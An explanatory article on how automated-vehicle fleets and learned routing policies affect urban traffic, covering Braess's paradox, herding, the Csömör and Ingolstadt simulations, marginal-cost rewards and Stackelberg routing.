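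Conversely, if the automated cars kept headways about 18% longer than people do, drivers would stop taking the detour through B, and total delay would fall to 10,640. At low speed, the automated cars in Lyu and colleagues' recordings did keep longer gaps than people. We therefore cannot predict a fleet's effect on a network from whether it raises or lowers the capacity of one road.

Another of Mehr and Horowitz's examples uses a network shaped like Braess's in which only the shortcut gains capacity from automation. When 10% of cars are automated, total delay rises from 504.3 to 518.6. (These totals require a smaller capacity for the shortcut than the paper prints, but delay also rises if the printed value is used.) The higher figure comes from the worst of several possible equilibria. If the automated cars all stayed off the shortcut, total delay would not change. When all drivers are human,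 total delay in such a network is the same at every equilibrium, so a planner can predict it, but in mixed traffic it can depend on which cars use which road.

Mehr and Horowitz also prove that total delay never increases as more cars become automated if all traffic shares one origin and one destination and automation raises the capacity of every road by the same proportion. Cities do not meet these conditions, because trips start and end in many different places, and close following raises capacity more on a motorway than on a street with traffic lights and pedestrians.

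The 4/3 bound also fails in mixed traffic, as Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani show with two parallel roads in *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (2018). In an illustrative version of their example, 100 human-driven and 900 automated cars make the same trip. The first road always takes 10 minutes. The second takes one minute for every 10 human-driven cars, and automated cars add no delay to it. If every car seeks the quickest route, all 1,000 end up on the second road and take 10 minutes each, for a total of 10,000 minutes. If the 100 human drivers used the first road instead, they would still take 10 minutes each, but the automated cars would have no delay, and the total would be 1,000 minutes. The ratio between the totals is 10, and raising the proportion of automated cars can make it arbitrarily large.

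Real cars always take up some space, so Lazar and colleagues also derive a bound that depends on k, the largest ratio on any road of the space one kind of car needs to the space the other needs. With proportional delays, the price of anarchy is at most 4/(4 − k) or 4k/3, whichever is smaller. (The first formula applies only when k is below 4.) When k is 1, the bound is the familiar 4/3. When k is 2, the bound is 2, and it is reached in one of their examples, where automated cars need half as much space as human-driven ones on the first road and twice as much on the second. If each kind of car uses the road where it takes up more space, all trips take twice as long as they would if the two kinds swapped roads. Nobody switches, because both roads take the same time.

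An automated car could well need less space on one road and more on another. Lazar and colleagues suggest it might follow closely on a motorway but keep a longer gap on neighbourhood streets to protect pedestrians. They consider values of k between 1 and 4 realistic.

These results show what is possible in simplified networks, and nobody has measured such an effect on public roads. The simplifications Lazar and colleagues list include that their model has no jammed state, in which a road is slow and carries few moving cars, and that traffic on one road never affects another. The benefit may also be small until automated cars are common. If they can follow closely only behind other automated cars, and the two kinds of car mix at random, at a 10% share only 1% of all vehicles keep the shorter gap.

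### One operator routing many cars

The analysis so far assumes that every car, automated or not, seeks its own quickest route. An operator with thousands of cars has a reason to route them differently, because each car can delay the operator's other cars. If one operator controlled every trip and minimised total travel time, it would choose the system optimum. A new road could then never increase total travel time, since the operator could leave it empty. Nagurney (2020) notes that the paradox occurs only when users choose their routes independently.

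An operator that controls only part of the traffic counts the delay among its own cars and ignores the rest. In Braess's network with the shortcut open, moving one car off a narrow road and onto a wide one costs that car 5 minutes. It also saves a hundredth of a minute for each car left on the narrow road. If the operator has 500 cars there, its own saving is 5 minutes, which just covers the cost. A fleet with fewer than 500 of the 4,000 trips therefore sends all its cars through the shortcut, exactly as independent drivers do. A larger fleet keeps 500 cars on the shortcut and spreads the others over the two old routes. If all other drivers keep choosing the quickest route, the average times in minutes are:

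| Fleet's share of trips | Fleet's trips | Other drivers' trips | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12.5% | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 25% | 78.8 | 75 | 75.9 |
| 50% | 74.4 | 65 | 69.7 |
| 75% | 69.6 | 55 | 65.9 |
| 100% | 64.7 | – | 64.7 |

In this network, coordination helps everyone, but it helps people who drive themselves more than it helps the fleet's passengers. At a 50% share, three quarters of the fleet's passengers take 77.5 minutes, while people who drive themselves take 65. The operator might soon lose those passengers. A suitable toll might induce the fleet to take everyone's delay into account. It would then keep all its cars off the shortcut at this share, and the average trip would fall further, to 67.5 minutes.

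Coordination can also make traffic worse. Suppose that a fleet of 1,000 cars can use either a private road, which takes one minute for every 50 cars, or a public road. The public road takes 5 minutes plus one minute for every 200 cars, and 3,000 other drivers have no alternative to it. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic is exact:

| How the fleet chooses routes | Fleet cars on the public road | Fleet's average trip | Other drivers' trips | Total travel time |
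|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each car takes its quickest route | 0 | 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 80,000 minutes |
| One operator minimises the fleet's total | 400 | 16 minutes | 22 minutes | 82,000 minutes |
| System optimum | 100 | 18.3 minutes | 20.5 minutes | 79,750 minutes |

When each car decides for itself, none leaves the private road, because both roads take 20 minutes. The operator moves cars to the public road because each move speeds up the fleet cars that stay on the private road. It ignores the delay to the 3,000 drivers on the public road, so it moves four times as many cars as it should. The operator would see a 20% improvement in its own trip records, but total travel time would have risen, which no one could discover without timing the other drivers.

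The computer scientist Chien-Chung Huang constructed networks with one origin, one destination and no private road in which total travel time rises after several operators merge and route their cars as one. He also proved that merging never raises total travel time if delays are proportional and the network belongs to a simple class that includes any network built by joining roads end to end or side by side. Braess's network with its shortcut is outside this class.

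In the worst case, competing large fleets use roads less efficiently than independent drivers. If a few operators each divide their cars among routes to suit themselves, the highest possible price of anarchy with proportional delays is 3/2, compared with 4/3 for independent drivers. In many networks, though, large operators do better than individuals. These calculations all assume that operators know how delay grows on each road and have settled on their routes. Fleets that learn from experience may never meet these conditions.

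## What happens when a fleet learns its routes

A fleet that has to learn which routes are fast may never settle into a user equilibrium, because its cars' own choices make the information they act on outdated.

### How identical cars herd

Suppose 1,000 cars make the same trip every morning and can take either of two routes. Each route takes 10 + x/100 minutes when x cars use it. If the cars split evenly, every trip takes 15 minutes and nobody can save time by switching.

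Now suppose every car follows the same rule and takes whichever route was quicker yesterday. If all 1,000 start on route A, they take 20 minutes, while the empty route B would have taken 10. The next morning they all take B, which now takes 20 minutes, and the morning after that they all go back to A. They keep switching indefinitely, and every trip takes a third longer than it needs to. This is usually called herding. The equilibrium here is also the system optimum, unlike in Braess's network, but the cars never reach it.

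Herding on this scale requires both a shared rule and old information. If each car instead chose its route by coin toss, the split would typically be about 16 cars away from even, and one route would be about 20 seconds slower than the other. Those cars would also share a rule, so copies of one policy can avoid herding if the policy includes some randomness or if the cars receive different information.

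The effect of delay is easier to see with a gentler rule. Suppose 60 cars switch to the faster route for each minute of difference between yesterday's travel times. If 600 cars take route A and 400 take route B, the difference is 2 minutes, so 120 cars leave route A and the split becomes 480 and 520. The next day 24 cars move back, and the routes are almost even. If the cars follow the same rule with information that is one day older, the daily number on route A runs 600, 600, 480, 360, 384, 552, 691, and the swings keep growing. With yesterday's times, traffic settles as long as fewer than 100 cars switch per minute of difference. With times from the day before yesterday, the limit is 50. Live traffic data shorten the delay but don't remove it, since a road that looks empty when 200 cars choose it may be full when they get there.

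The damage also depends on the fleet's share of traffic. If a fleet with share p follows the all-or-nothing rule and everyone else stays evenly split, the fleet's trips take 15 + 5p minutes. Its passengers lose three seconds at a 1% share and two minutes at 40%. Other drivers lose nothing on average, because half of them are on the route the fleet has just left. An operator could therefore spot herding in its own trip records and would have a reason to stop it. That is not true of selfish routing in general, where the delay can fall on other people.

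### What navigation apps have done to side streets

Navigation apps already route many drivers with the same software. The Los Angeles Times' *California Commute* (2015) described Google Maps and Waze sending cars off congested freeways and through Sherman Oaks, a hillside district with steep, winding streets and few stoplights. Many commuters liked Waze, but residents of once-quiet streets had to live with the traffic. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns' streets* describes similar diversions onto secondary roads, which wore out under traffic they were not built for and became more dangerous for pedestrians. Many mayors and traffic managers wanted the apps to suggest only highways and main roads.

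In a Washington Post report that the NZ Herald reprinted, traffic engineers said that the apps are good at moving cars past bottlenecks and that their effect is positive apart from the problems on side streets. Paul Silberman, an engineer in Maryland, called the disputes "an unintended consequence of this great technology." Side-street residents had complained about through traffic for years before the apps existed, so some of these cars would have come anyway.

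These accounts are good evidence that drivers used the side streets, but they do not measure how much of the traffic the apps caused or whether total travel time rose. The warning about total travel time comes from a University of California, Berkeley modelling study, described in Planetizen's *Navigation Apps Might Hurt Traffic Congestion More Than Help*. In some of the study's scenarios, apps could help the individual driver but make overall congestion worse. The researchers thought that automated vehicles could add to the problem.

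Both the engineers and the modellers could be right. When the main road is jammed and the side street is empty, the first drivers to divert save time and relieve the main road. As more follow, the side street fills until it is no quicker, and by then the diverted cars may be holding up other traffic where they rejoin the main road. Total travel time can fall in the first stage and rise in the second. Finding out which stage a city has reached would require timing all the affected drivers with and without the diversions, at similar levels of demand.

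### How simulated cars learn a route

App users mostly follow a route that software has calculated. Researchers at Jagiellonian University in Kraków have studied fleets that learn routes by trial and error instead, and all the simulations in the rest of this section are theirs. *RouteRL* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) describes their open-source program, which simulates the same commute over and over. Every driver has a fixed origin, destination and departure time, and each day picks one of a few set routes and keeps to it until arrival. The traffic simulator SUMO then moves all the cars and records how long each trip took.

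At first all the drivers are human. In Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025), *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, each human driver remembers an expected time for every route. After a trip, the new expectation for the route taken is 80% of the old one plus 20% of the time just experienced. If a driver expected 10 minutes and the trip took 15, the expectation rises to 11. The driver then chooses among the routes with probabilities

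P(route i) = exp(β × cᵢ) / Σ exp(β × cⱼ)

where cᵢ is the expected time on route i, the sum runs over all the driver's routes, and β is a negative number that differs from person to person. With expected times of 10 and 12 minutes, a driver with β = −0.8 takes the quicker route 83% of the time, and one with β = −0.2 takes it 60% of the time. This variation keeps simulated people from herding.

Once the human drivers' route choices have settled, the program makes some of their cars automated. These accelerate and keep gaps exactly as the human-driven cars do, so any change in travel times comes from routing alone. Before choosing a route, each automated car observes which routes other cars making the same trip took in the previous five minutes. After arriving, it receives a reward that depends on travel times. A small neural network estimates the reward for each route, and the car adjusts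 the network after each day's trip. To gather experience, the car chooses its route at random on 99% of days at first and on about 13% after 1,000 days.

Learning routes is difficult because all the automated cars do it at once. Suppose one car learns that route A is quick while most of the others are trying route B. The others learn this too and move to A, so A is no longer quick. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the general problem that each agent's learning changes the environment for all the others. In the Akman experiment, each car also learns from a memory of its last 256 trips. Some of those trips come from days when the other cars behaved quite differently, so the car's learning lags behind current traffic, much as in the two-route example.

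### Six objectives in a Hungarian town

Akman and colleagues applied this method to the street network of Csömör, a small town near Budapest. They gave 1,200 human drivers 1,000 days to settle, then replaced 377 of them, just under a third, with automated cars. For the next 3,000 days only the automated cars learned. For the last 2,000, the human drivers adapted as well. The team ran the experiment with six different rewards, three times each, and compared average travel times at the end with those before the automated cars arrived:

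| Objective | What each automated car tried to minimise | Automated cars' travel time | Human drivers' travel time | Everyone's travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own time | −4.6% | +0.7% | −1.0% |
| Collaborative | Half its own time, half the fleet's average | −4.3% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
| Competitive | Twice its own time, minus the human average | −4.6% | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Social | Half its own time, half everyone's average | −4.2% | +0.7% | −0.9% |
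| Altruistic | Everyone's average | +23.1% | −0.3% | +7.1% |
| Malicious | Minus the human average | +36.3% | +5.4% | +15.1% |

The first four objectives had nearly the same effect, though they sound very different. The automated cars crowded onto the best routes, and some human drivers moved to worse ones. Human drivers lost about two seconds on a five-minute trip, but traffic as a whole became slightly faster.

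The strangest result came from the altruistic cars, which tried to minimise everyone's travel time but made the average trip 7% longer. A likely reason is that a car's choice barely affected its own reward, which averaged the travel times of all cars that set off within five minutes before or after it, typically a couple of hundred. This would also explain why the social objective, which added everyone's average to a car's own time, changed so little, since the car could clearly influence only its own time.

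Under every objective, human drivers between some origins and destinations lost time while others were unaffected or gained, differences that averages for the whole town don't show. On one trip, the malicious cars made unusual use of the longest route, apparently because traffic on it has priority at a junction near the destination and can hold up cars on the other two routes.

The Csömör test is very small. It had only four combinations of origin and destination, and the routes take between about 40 seconds and just over three minutes on empty roads.

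### Larger networks

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, ran a similar experiment on part of the German city of Ingolstadt, with 1,035 vehicles and 306 origin-destination pairs, each with four routes. When 40% of the vehicles became selfish automated cars, those cars' average travel time fell by 3.7%, while human drivers' rose by 1.7%. The average across all vehicles fell by 0.5%. Human drivers also lost time in the French town of Provins, at every share of automated cars tested. A reward that penalized each automated car for delaying others reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

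In Ingolstadt, the selfish fleet improved average travel time by making 40% of drivers better off at the expense of the other 60%. An operator or a city that looked only at total travel time would count this as a success. However, the human drivers had stopped learning before the automated cars arrived and kept choosing routes with fixed probabilities. Real drivers who found their usual route slower would try another, which might reduce their loss or spread it to other streets.

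Learning does not always work even this well. *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark of 29 real road networks, each with a realistic pattern of trips. It compares learned routing with three simple baselines: letting the model of human drivers choose, sending every car down the route that is quickest on an empty road, and choosing at random. The paper concludes that the best current learning methods "rarely outperformed humans", despite long and computationally heavy training.

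That conclusion comes from tests on three of the networks, with 40% of drivers letting the fleet choose their routes. According to the team's conference slides, *Urban Routing Benchmark for RL-equipped Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, many of the learning methods hardly beat random choice, which is harder to beat than it sounds because it spreads cars over the available routes. Only QMIX, which trains the cars together to improve a joint score, did better than the human drivers, and it did so inconsistently and only on the St Arnoult network. When the learned methods failed, human drivers were worse off and traffic became less efficient.

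The later Ingolstadt fleet beat the drivers it replaced, using a different learning method and 10,000 days of training instead of 6,000. So the benchmark doesn't prove that learned routing must fail at this scale. But human drivers lost time whether the fleet learned well or badly.

Ten thousand daily commutes would take more than 27 years, so a fleet that learned this way would have to do most of its training in simulation. In *Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Psarou, Akman and colleagues argue that simulation is not good enough, because nobody has an accurate model of how people choose routes. Training on real streets would avoid that problem but could destabilise traffic, and human drivers would keep changing their behaviour in response. Psarou and colleagues want city authorities to work with machine-learning researchers to monitor the routing algorithms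 that car companies propose. Their experiments support their claim that learning is slow and unreliable. To forecast worse traffic, they also have to assume that companies will route their cars with this kind of learning.

### A fleet that has nothing left to learn

*Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025) assumes a fleet that has already solved the learning problem. The fleet's central controller knows exactly how delay grows on each road and correctly predicts every day how many human drivers will take each route. It then divides the fleet's cars among the routes to suit its goal.

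The setting has 1,000 drivers and two routes across a bottleneck. When empty, route A takes 5 minutes and route B takes 15, but B can carry more traffic. Human drivers learn from their own trips, as in Csömör, but each also has a fixed preference for one route. According to the formulas, about two thirds of them choose A, which then takes about 14 minutes, while B takes nearly 18.

A small selfish fleet exploits this difference by sending all its cars along A. By the same formulas, replacing 10% of the drivers with the fleet shortens the fleet's average trip from about 15.1 minutes to about 14.2 and lengthens the remaining human drivers' average to about 15.3. The average for all 1,000 cars rises slightly. Jamróz and colleagues find this outcome the most disturbing because the fleet gains and everyone else loses, though no one intends harm.

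A large fleet keeps some of its cars off route A so that its cars delay each other less. As with the large operator in Braess's network, this brings traffic closer to the system optimum. In the standard setting, once the fleet's share passed around 25%, human drivers gained from its arrival, and they gained more than the fleet did. In *RouteRL*'s Manhattan simulation, too, the automated cars' advantage over human drivers shrank when their share rose from 12.5% to 20%. The improvement makes traffic less fair, because at the system optimum the cars on route B take over six minutes longer than those on route A.

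The result also depends on how human drivers choose their routes and how heavy the traffic is. A fleet gained most when those choices were scattered and traffic was moderate. When nearly all drivers already chose the quicker route, the fleet could gain little, and a large fleet mainly helped the human drivers. In very heavy traffic, it made little difference who chose the routes.

Jamróz and colleagues also tried fleets designed to slow human drivers down. When such a fleet made up a large share of traffic, it sometimes made traffic swing back and forth between the routes, because the fleet could change its plan every day while people needed several days to adapt. This deliberate herding also hurt the fleet. Yet when drivers could choose each day whether to join the fleet or drive themselves, fleets with hostile strategies ended up with the largest market shares. The rule for switching was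 crude, but the result raises the possibility that an operator could profit from making other people's trips worse.

### Would a real fleet behave like this?

Today's operators may not choose routes in any of these ways. A robotaxi company could search for the quickest path using live traffic speeds, much as a navigation app does. Its cars could still herd or settle into a bad equilibrium, but there would be no risk of 400 cars failing to learn together. Robotaxi trips also differ from the simulated commute because a taxi seldom makes the same trip at the same minute on thousands of consecutive days, often drives empty to its next passenger, and can change its route on the way.

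In the simulated fleets in Csömör and Ingolstadt, each car trained its own network on its own experience, so the cars shared a learning method and an objective but not a single policy. An operator that installed one network in every car might get more herding, since cars with the same inputs would make the same choice. It might get less if the network also received each car's identity or the routes already assigned to the others.

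The simulated human drivers are probably less realistic. They learn only from their own trips, whereas many real drivers check an app before setting off. Jamróz and colleagues acknowledge that better information could make drivers harder to exploit, though they expect real streets to give a fleet more opportunities than two routes do. It is also debatable whether a driver who strongly prefers route B has lost anything by taking it, since the loss is measured in minutes and the model assumes that people care about things besides time.

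The Csömör and Ingolstadt fleets made up 31% and 40% of traffic, far above robotaxis' share in a large city today. In the two-route model, a selfish fleet with a 1% share would add less than two seconds to a human driver's trip of about 15 minutes. Ordinary day-to-day variation would hide an effect that small, and even the 1.7% effect measured in Ingolstadt would be hard to detect on real streets.

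Herding depends on the fleet's share of traffic on the affected routes. That share is much higher when many robotaxis leave a concert hall at once, and all of them may receive the same map and speed data. Unlike a navigation app, which cannot be sure that its users will follow its directions, an operator knows where it has just sent the first 20 cars and can send the next 20 another way.

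## Making a policy count the delay it imposes on others

An operator that can route each car differently still has to decide whether to save time for the passenger, its own fleet, or everyone on the road. Each goal can call for a different route.

### One trip, three goals

*The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks* (Battifarano and Qian, 2023) gives an example in which the goals conflict. We can read its costs as minutes and each unit of traffic as 100 cars. A hundred cars travel from A to B by either of two roads. The first road takes a tenth of a minute for every car on it, and also carries 275 cars making other trips. The second takes 50 minutes plus a hundredth of a minute for every car on it, and also carries 1,300 cars making other trips. One operator runs 5 of the cars going from A to B, all 275 of the other cars on the first road, and 100 of the other cars on the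 second.

If all the cars from A to B start on the first road, the cost of sending one of the operator's five cars each way is:

| What the operator counts | First road | Second road |
|---|---|---|
| The passenger's own time | 37.5 minutes | 63 minutes |
| Also the delay to its other cars | 65.4 minutes | 64 minutes |
| Also the delay to everyone else | 74.9 minutes | 76 minutes |

The first road is better for the passenger and for traffic as a whole, but the operator does better by sending its five cars down the second. Those five passengers arrive about 25 minutes later. The fleet's total travel time falls by just under 5 minutes, while the total for all drivers rises by about 8 minutes.

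In Braess's network, the passenger wants the shortcut, drivers as a whole would be better off if the car took a wide road, and the operator's preference depends on the size of its fleet.

### A toll equal to the delay

If x cars use a road and each takes t(x) minutes, their total travel time is x × t(x). One more car raises that total by

t(x) + x × t′(x)

where t′(x) is the rate at which travel time rises with each extra car. The driver already bears the first term, and a marginal-cost toll charges for the second, the delay to everyone else on the road:

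toll = flow × rate at which delay rises with flow

At the system optimum in the 4,000-driver Braess network, each narrow road carries 2,250 cars, and each car adds a hundredth of a minute to the trip of every other car on that road. The toll on each narrow road is therefore 2,250 × 1/100 = 22.5 minutes. The wide roads have no toll because traffic doesn't affect their travel time.

| Route | Travel time | Toll | Total cost |
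|---|---|---|---|
| Old route through A | 67.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Old route through B | 67.5 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Shortcut | 45 minutes | 45 minutes | 90 minutes |

Travel time plus toll, in minutes, is now the same on all three routes, so no driver gains by switching and traffic stays at the system optimum. A city would charge money instead of minutes. If drivers valued a minute at 20 cents, the toll would be $4.50 on each narrow road.

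Without the toll, every trip took 80 minutes, so drivers are worse off with it unless the city returns the revenue, which is worth about 25 minutes per driver. This may be one reason road pricing is unpopular. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (Sharon, Albert and colleagues, 2017) suggests an opt-in scheme that pays drivers to sign up and then charges them tolls based on their routes.

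### From a toll to a training reward

Engineers can build the same charge into a policy's training, without any money changing hands:

reward = −(own travel time) − β × (delay imposed on others)

The weight β sets how much the delay to others matters, and β = 0 gives a selfish car. To measure the delay a car imposes, the engineers simulate a day's traffic, then simulate it again without that car while every other car keeps its route. The delay is the difference in the other cars' travel times.

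This gives a car clearer feedback than the altruistic reward that made traffic worse in Akman and colleagues' experiment, because the second simulation removes most of the other cars' influence.

Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicles need Social Awareness to Find Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested a reward of this kind. They recorded the delays in a marginal-cost matrix, with a column for each automated car and a row for each car it might delay. The sum of a column is the total delay that one automated car imposes. Before adding up each column, they applied a function that converts every large delay to a value near 1. If the delays are in seconds, as in their sample matrix, a delay of 21 seconds counts for hardly more than one of 3 seconds. The reward therefore depends more on how many cars are delayed than on how long each one waits.

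Their toy network had 10 automated cars, 12 human drivers and two routes. Cars on the shorter route had to give way to cars on the longer one where the routes met, so one car on the longer route could hold up several others. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), a fuller account of the study, reports results for three learning algorithms. Without random variation in traffic, selfish automated cars averaged 62 to 66 seconds and human drivers 64 to 70. When the reward included the delay to all drivers, automated cars averaged 58 to 59 seconds and human drivers 51 to 52.

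These are large improvements, but the network involves no conflict of interest, because the shorter route is best both for each car and for traffic as a whole. The human drivers had all settled on that route before the automated cars arrived. The selfish cars did badly because they failed to learn that it was best, so the experiment shows that the new reward makes learning easier.

The test on the street network of Saint-Arnoult did include a conflict, because the user equilibrium there differs from the system optimum. Ten of 111 drivers switched to automated cars, which learned for 300 simulated days. When the reward included the delay to all drivers, total travel time fell from 27,493.92 to 27,488.84 seconds (about 0.02%). Total time for the ten automated cars fell from 1,855.05 to 1,847.85 seconds (0.4%), so the human drivers lost about 2 seconds between them. Six of the ten automated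 cars became faster, but one car, on a seven-minute trip, accounted for nearly all of the group's gain. Total travel time in the runs with the selfish reward had a standard deviation of over 15 seconds, three times the improvement, so the test provides little evidence for or against the change in reward.

The later experiment in Ingolstadt is better evidence. With 40% of vehicles automated, Psarou and colleagues compared selfish cars with cars trained at β = 0.1, this time adding up the delays without compressing them. The new reward cut the increase in human drivers' travel times by about a third, from 1.66% to 1.06%. The overall improvement in travel time grew from 0.50% to 0.88%, and the automated cars did about as well as the selfish ones had.

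In theory, β = 1 should lead to the system optimum, because the car then counts everyone's time equally. But in Ingolstadt, raising β to 0.2 helped human drivers only slightly more and lost most of the overall gain, and at 0.5 the system did worse still. One possible reason is that removing a car from a microsimulation slightly shifts the timing of many others, and this noise, summed over 1,034 vehicles, may hide the delay the car caused. According to the theoretical analysis in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* (2008), traffic can also get stuck in an inefficient pattern even when every driver is altruistic, because no driver can improve it alone.

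The method takes a lot of computation because each automated car needs its own extra simulation for every day of training. In Ingolstadt, that meant 4.14 million simulations. Applying the reward only to the 40% of automated cars whose choices seemed to matter most reduced the number to about 2.46 million and kept about two thirds of the benefit to human drivers.

### How much traffic a considerate operator must control

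An operator could also plan its cars' routes centrally for the benefit of all traffic. In Stackelberg routing, a leader assigns routes to the cars it controls, expecting all other drivers to respond by taking their own quickest routes. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (2021) traces the approach to a 1997 paper by Korilis and colleagues.

In the 4,000-driver Braess network, the leader must control 3,500 drivers, or 87.5% of the total, to reach the system optimum. Drivers who choose for themselves will all take the shortcut, and the optimum puts only 500 cars there.

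Many networks need a smaller share, because some drivers' quickest routes are also the ones they would take at the system optimum. Sharon and colleagues calculated the minimum for six standard test networks:

| Network | Share the leader must control | Travel time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 13% | 3.8% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 20% | 3.0% |
| Anaheim | 20% | 1.8% |
| Chicago, simplified | 27% | 2.3% |
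| Philadelphia | 50% | 3.4% |
| Chicago region | 53% | 5.1% |

These shares are best cases, because the calculation also picks which drivers the leader controls. A fleet of the right size would fall short if its customers made the wrong trips. The savings are also modest. The 3% saving for eastern Massachusetts is far below the one-third implied by the estimate from recorded speeds, which shows how much such figures depend on the assumed trips and delay curves.

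A leader with a smaller share can still help, but Sharon and colleagues note that finding its best plan is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Planners therefore use rules of thumb, such as sending the controlled cars to the slowest of the routes that the system optimum uses. *TASR* (2024) points out that the theory assumes other drivers see the leader's choices and respond to them, which real drivers can't do.

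A fleet that serves only itself can also bring traffic to the system optimum, but it has to be larger. Battifarano and Qian found that a socially routed fleet would have to make up about 14% of traffic in Sioux Falls and 31% in Pittsburgh, while a self-serving one would have to make up as much as 33% and 83%.

### Making copies behave differently

Herding has simpler remedies, which leave the policy's objective alone and stop its copies from all doing the same thing.

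Random route choice prevents herding, as the earlier coin-toss example showed, but some passengers get a slower route and the operator has to know the right odds. Suppose that 1,000 cars choose between two routes that take 10 and 12 minutes when empty, and each route takes a minute longer for every 100 cars on it. If each car tossed a fair coin, the second route would take about two minutes longer than the first, whereas sending 60% of them on the first route would make the times equal. An operator that tracks its own cars can assign them in that proportion instead of choosing routes at random.

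Staggered responses limit how many cars react to the same information. In the earlier herding example, all 1,000 cars switched between two equal routes every day. If only a tenth of the cars on the slower route switch each day, the first route carries 1,000 cars, then 900, then 810, and after a week its count stays between about 475 and 535. Travel times on the two routes then differ by less than 45 seconds instead of 10 minutes. But a fleet that reacts slowly to old information also reacts slowly to a crash or a closed road, so the operator would need a separate rule for emergencies.

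Running several different policies goes further, because cars with identical inputs may then make different choices. It could also keep one flaw from affecting every car. But each policy needs its own safety evidence. At Waymo's reported rate, its 271 million driverless miles would include only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and dividing those miles among four policies would leave less than one such crash per policy on average. Mixing different car-following controllers can also make a line of cars less stable, as the earlier calculations showed.

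None of these remedies fixes a bad objective. In Braess's network, 4,000 drivers with 4,000 different policies will all still take the shortcut if each policy picks the quickest route. The automated cars in Csömör and Ingolstadt each had their own neural network, yet selfish fleets slowed human drivers in both places.

Choosing routes at random can happen to shorten the average trip. If all 4,000 drivers in Braess's network chose among the three routes with equal odds, the average trip would take 65.6 minutes, close to the optimum of 64.7. But two thirds of them would be on routes 18 minutes slower than the quickest one, so training that rewarded shorter trips would soon remove the randomness.

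A hostile operator could use randomness to worsen delays. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) analyses a fleet that makes up half the traffic on two identical routes and whose operator aims to delay human drivers. The operator does this best by sending every fleet car down one route, picked at random, which makes travel times vary greatly.

### Would passengers accept slower routes?

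At the system optimum in Braess's network, even the passengers on the old routes arrive 12.5 minutes sooner than they would at the user equilibrium, where everyone chooses selfishly, and all of them could take turns on the shortcut. But Battifarano and Qian point out that on some networks the system optimum makes certain drivers slower than the user equilibrium does.

They still expect many people to accept an occasional slower route. Ride-hailing passengers can do other things during the ride, and people already choose routes that Google Maps labels as slower but better for the environment. Passengers would also find it hard to check whether a quicker route existed. No measurements are given to support these arguments, and a service that depends on passengers not noticing slower routes could lose their trust once they do.

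The Ingolstadt experiment suggests that considerate cars can lose very little time. In one version, Psarou and colleagues gave the considerate reward to a random tenth of the automated cars. Those cars were 3.45% faster than the human drivers they had replaced, while the selfish ones were 3.78% faster. On a ten-minute trip the difference is 2 seconds, well within the variation between runs.

When the researchers chose the tenth of cars with the most influence on traffic, those cars became 0.18% slower while the selfish cars became 4.21% faster. Some of that gap may come from the kinds of trips the chosen cars made, but the result suggests that a few passengers could bear most of the delay. An operator could compensate them with lower fares.

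Another option is an artificial currency called karma, which people spend on faster routes when they are in a hurry. *Optimizing Urban Route Choice for Autonomous Vehicles using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Psarou, 2026) cites work in which karma achieved travel times similar to those under tolls without favouring richer drivers.

### Human drivers may fill the space

If a considerate fleet leaves a busy road, human drivers may move onto it until it is as slow as before. *On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (Toso, Parise and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can completely cancel the effect of a fleet that minimises its own average travel time. In one example with three parallel roads, total travel time does not change until the fleet reaches about 25% of traffic. Below that share, other drivers still use every road that the fleet uses, and they offset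 each of its moves.

Counting the delay can also make traffic worse. This example adapts one from *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024). A fleet of 1,000 cars can take a bridge, where travel time is one minute for every 100 cars, or a detour that always takes 20 minutes. Another 1,000 human drivers can use either route or a tunnel, closed to the fleet, that always takes 10 minutes. If the fleet is selfish, it takes the bridge, the human drivers take the tunnel, and every trip lasts 10 minutes.

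Now suppose each fleet car counts the delay it causes. A fleet car on the bridge spends 10 minutes travelling and adds 10 minutes of delay for others. That total equals the 20 minutes the detour takes, so the fleet may as well take the detour. Human drivers can then move from the tunnel to the bridge, where their trips still take 10 minutes. Nobody has gained, while the fleet's trips have doubled to 20 minutes. The fleet has no reason to return to the bridge, because it is as full as before.

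*Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) proves that making some of the traffic altruistic can raise total travel time by at most 50% if delays are proportional to traffic and roads join only end to end or side by side. That maximum occurs when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. When 1% is altruistic, the increase is at most 1%. If the roads all run side by side and every driver can use any of them, altruism never makes traffic worse.

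A Stackelberg leader would avoid this problem by predicting that human drivers would move to the bridge and keeping its own cars there. The training reward does not account for such moves, because it compares traffic with and without a car while holding everyone else's routes fixed. In Ingolstadt, the human drivers' habits were fixed, so they could not move into the space that the fleet left. The benefits there may shrink once people adapt.

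### When cities and companies disagree

Someone has to decide which rows of the marginal-cost matrix to add up, and therefore whose delay to count. Psarou and colleagues tried counting only the delay to other automated cars, and also the delay to all drivers. A company has a commercial reason to prefer the first, while a city would want at least the second. Even the sum over all drivers counts a full bus as one vehicle and leaves out pedestrians and residents of busy side streets.

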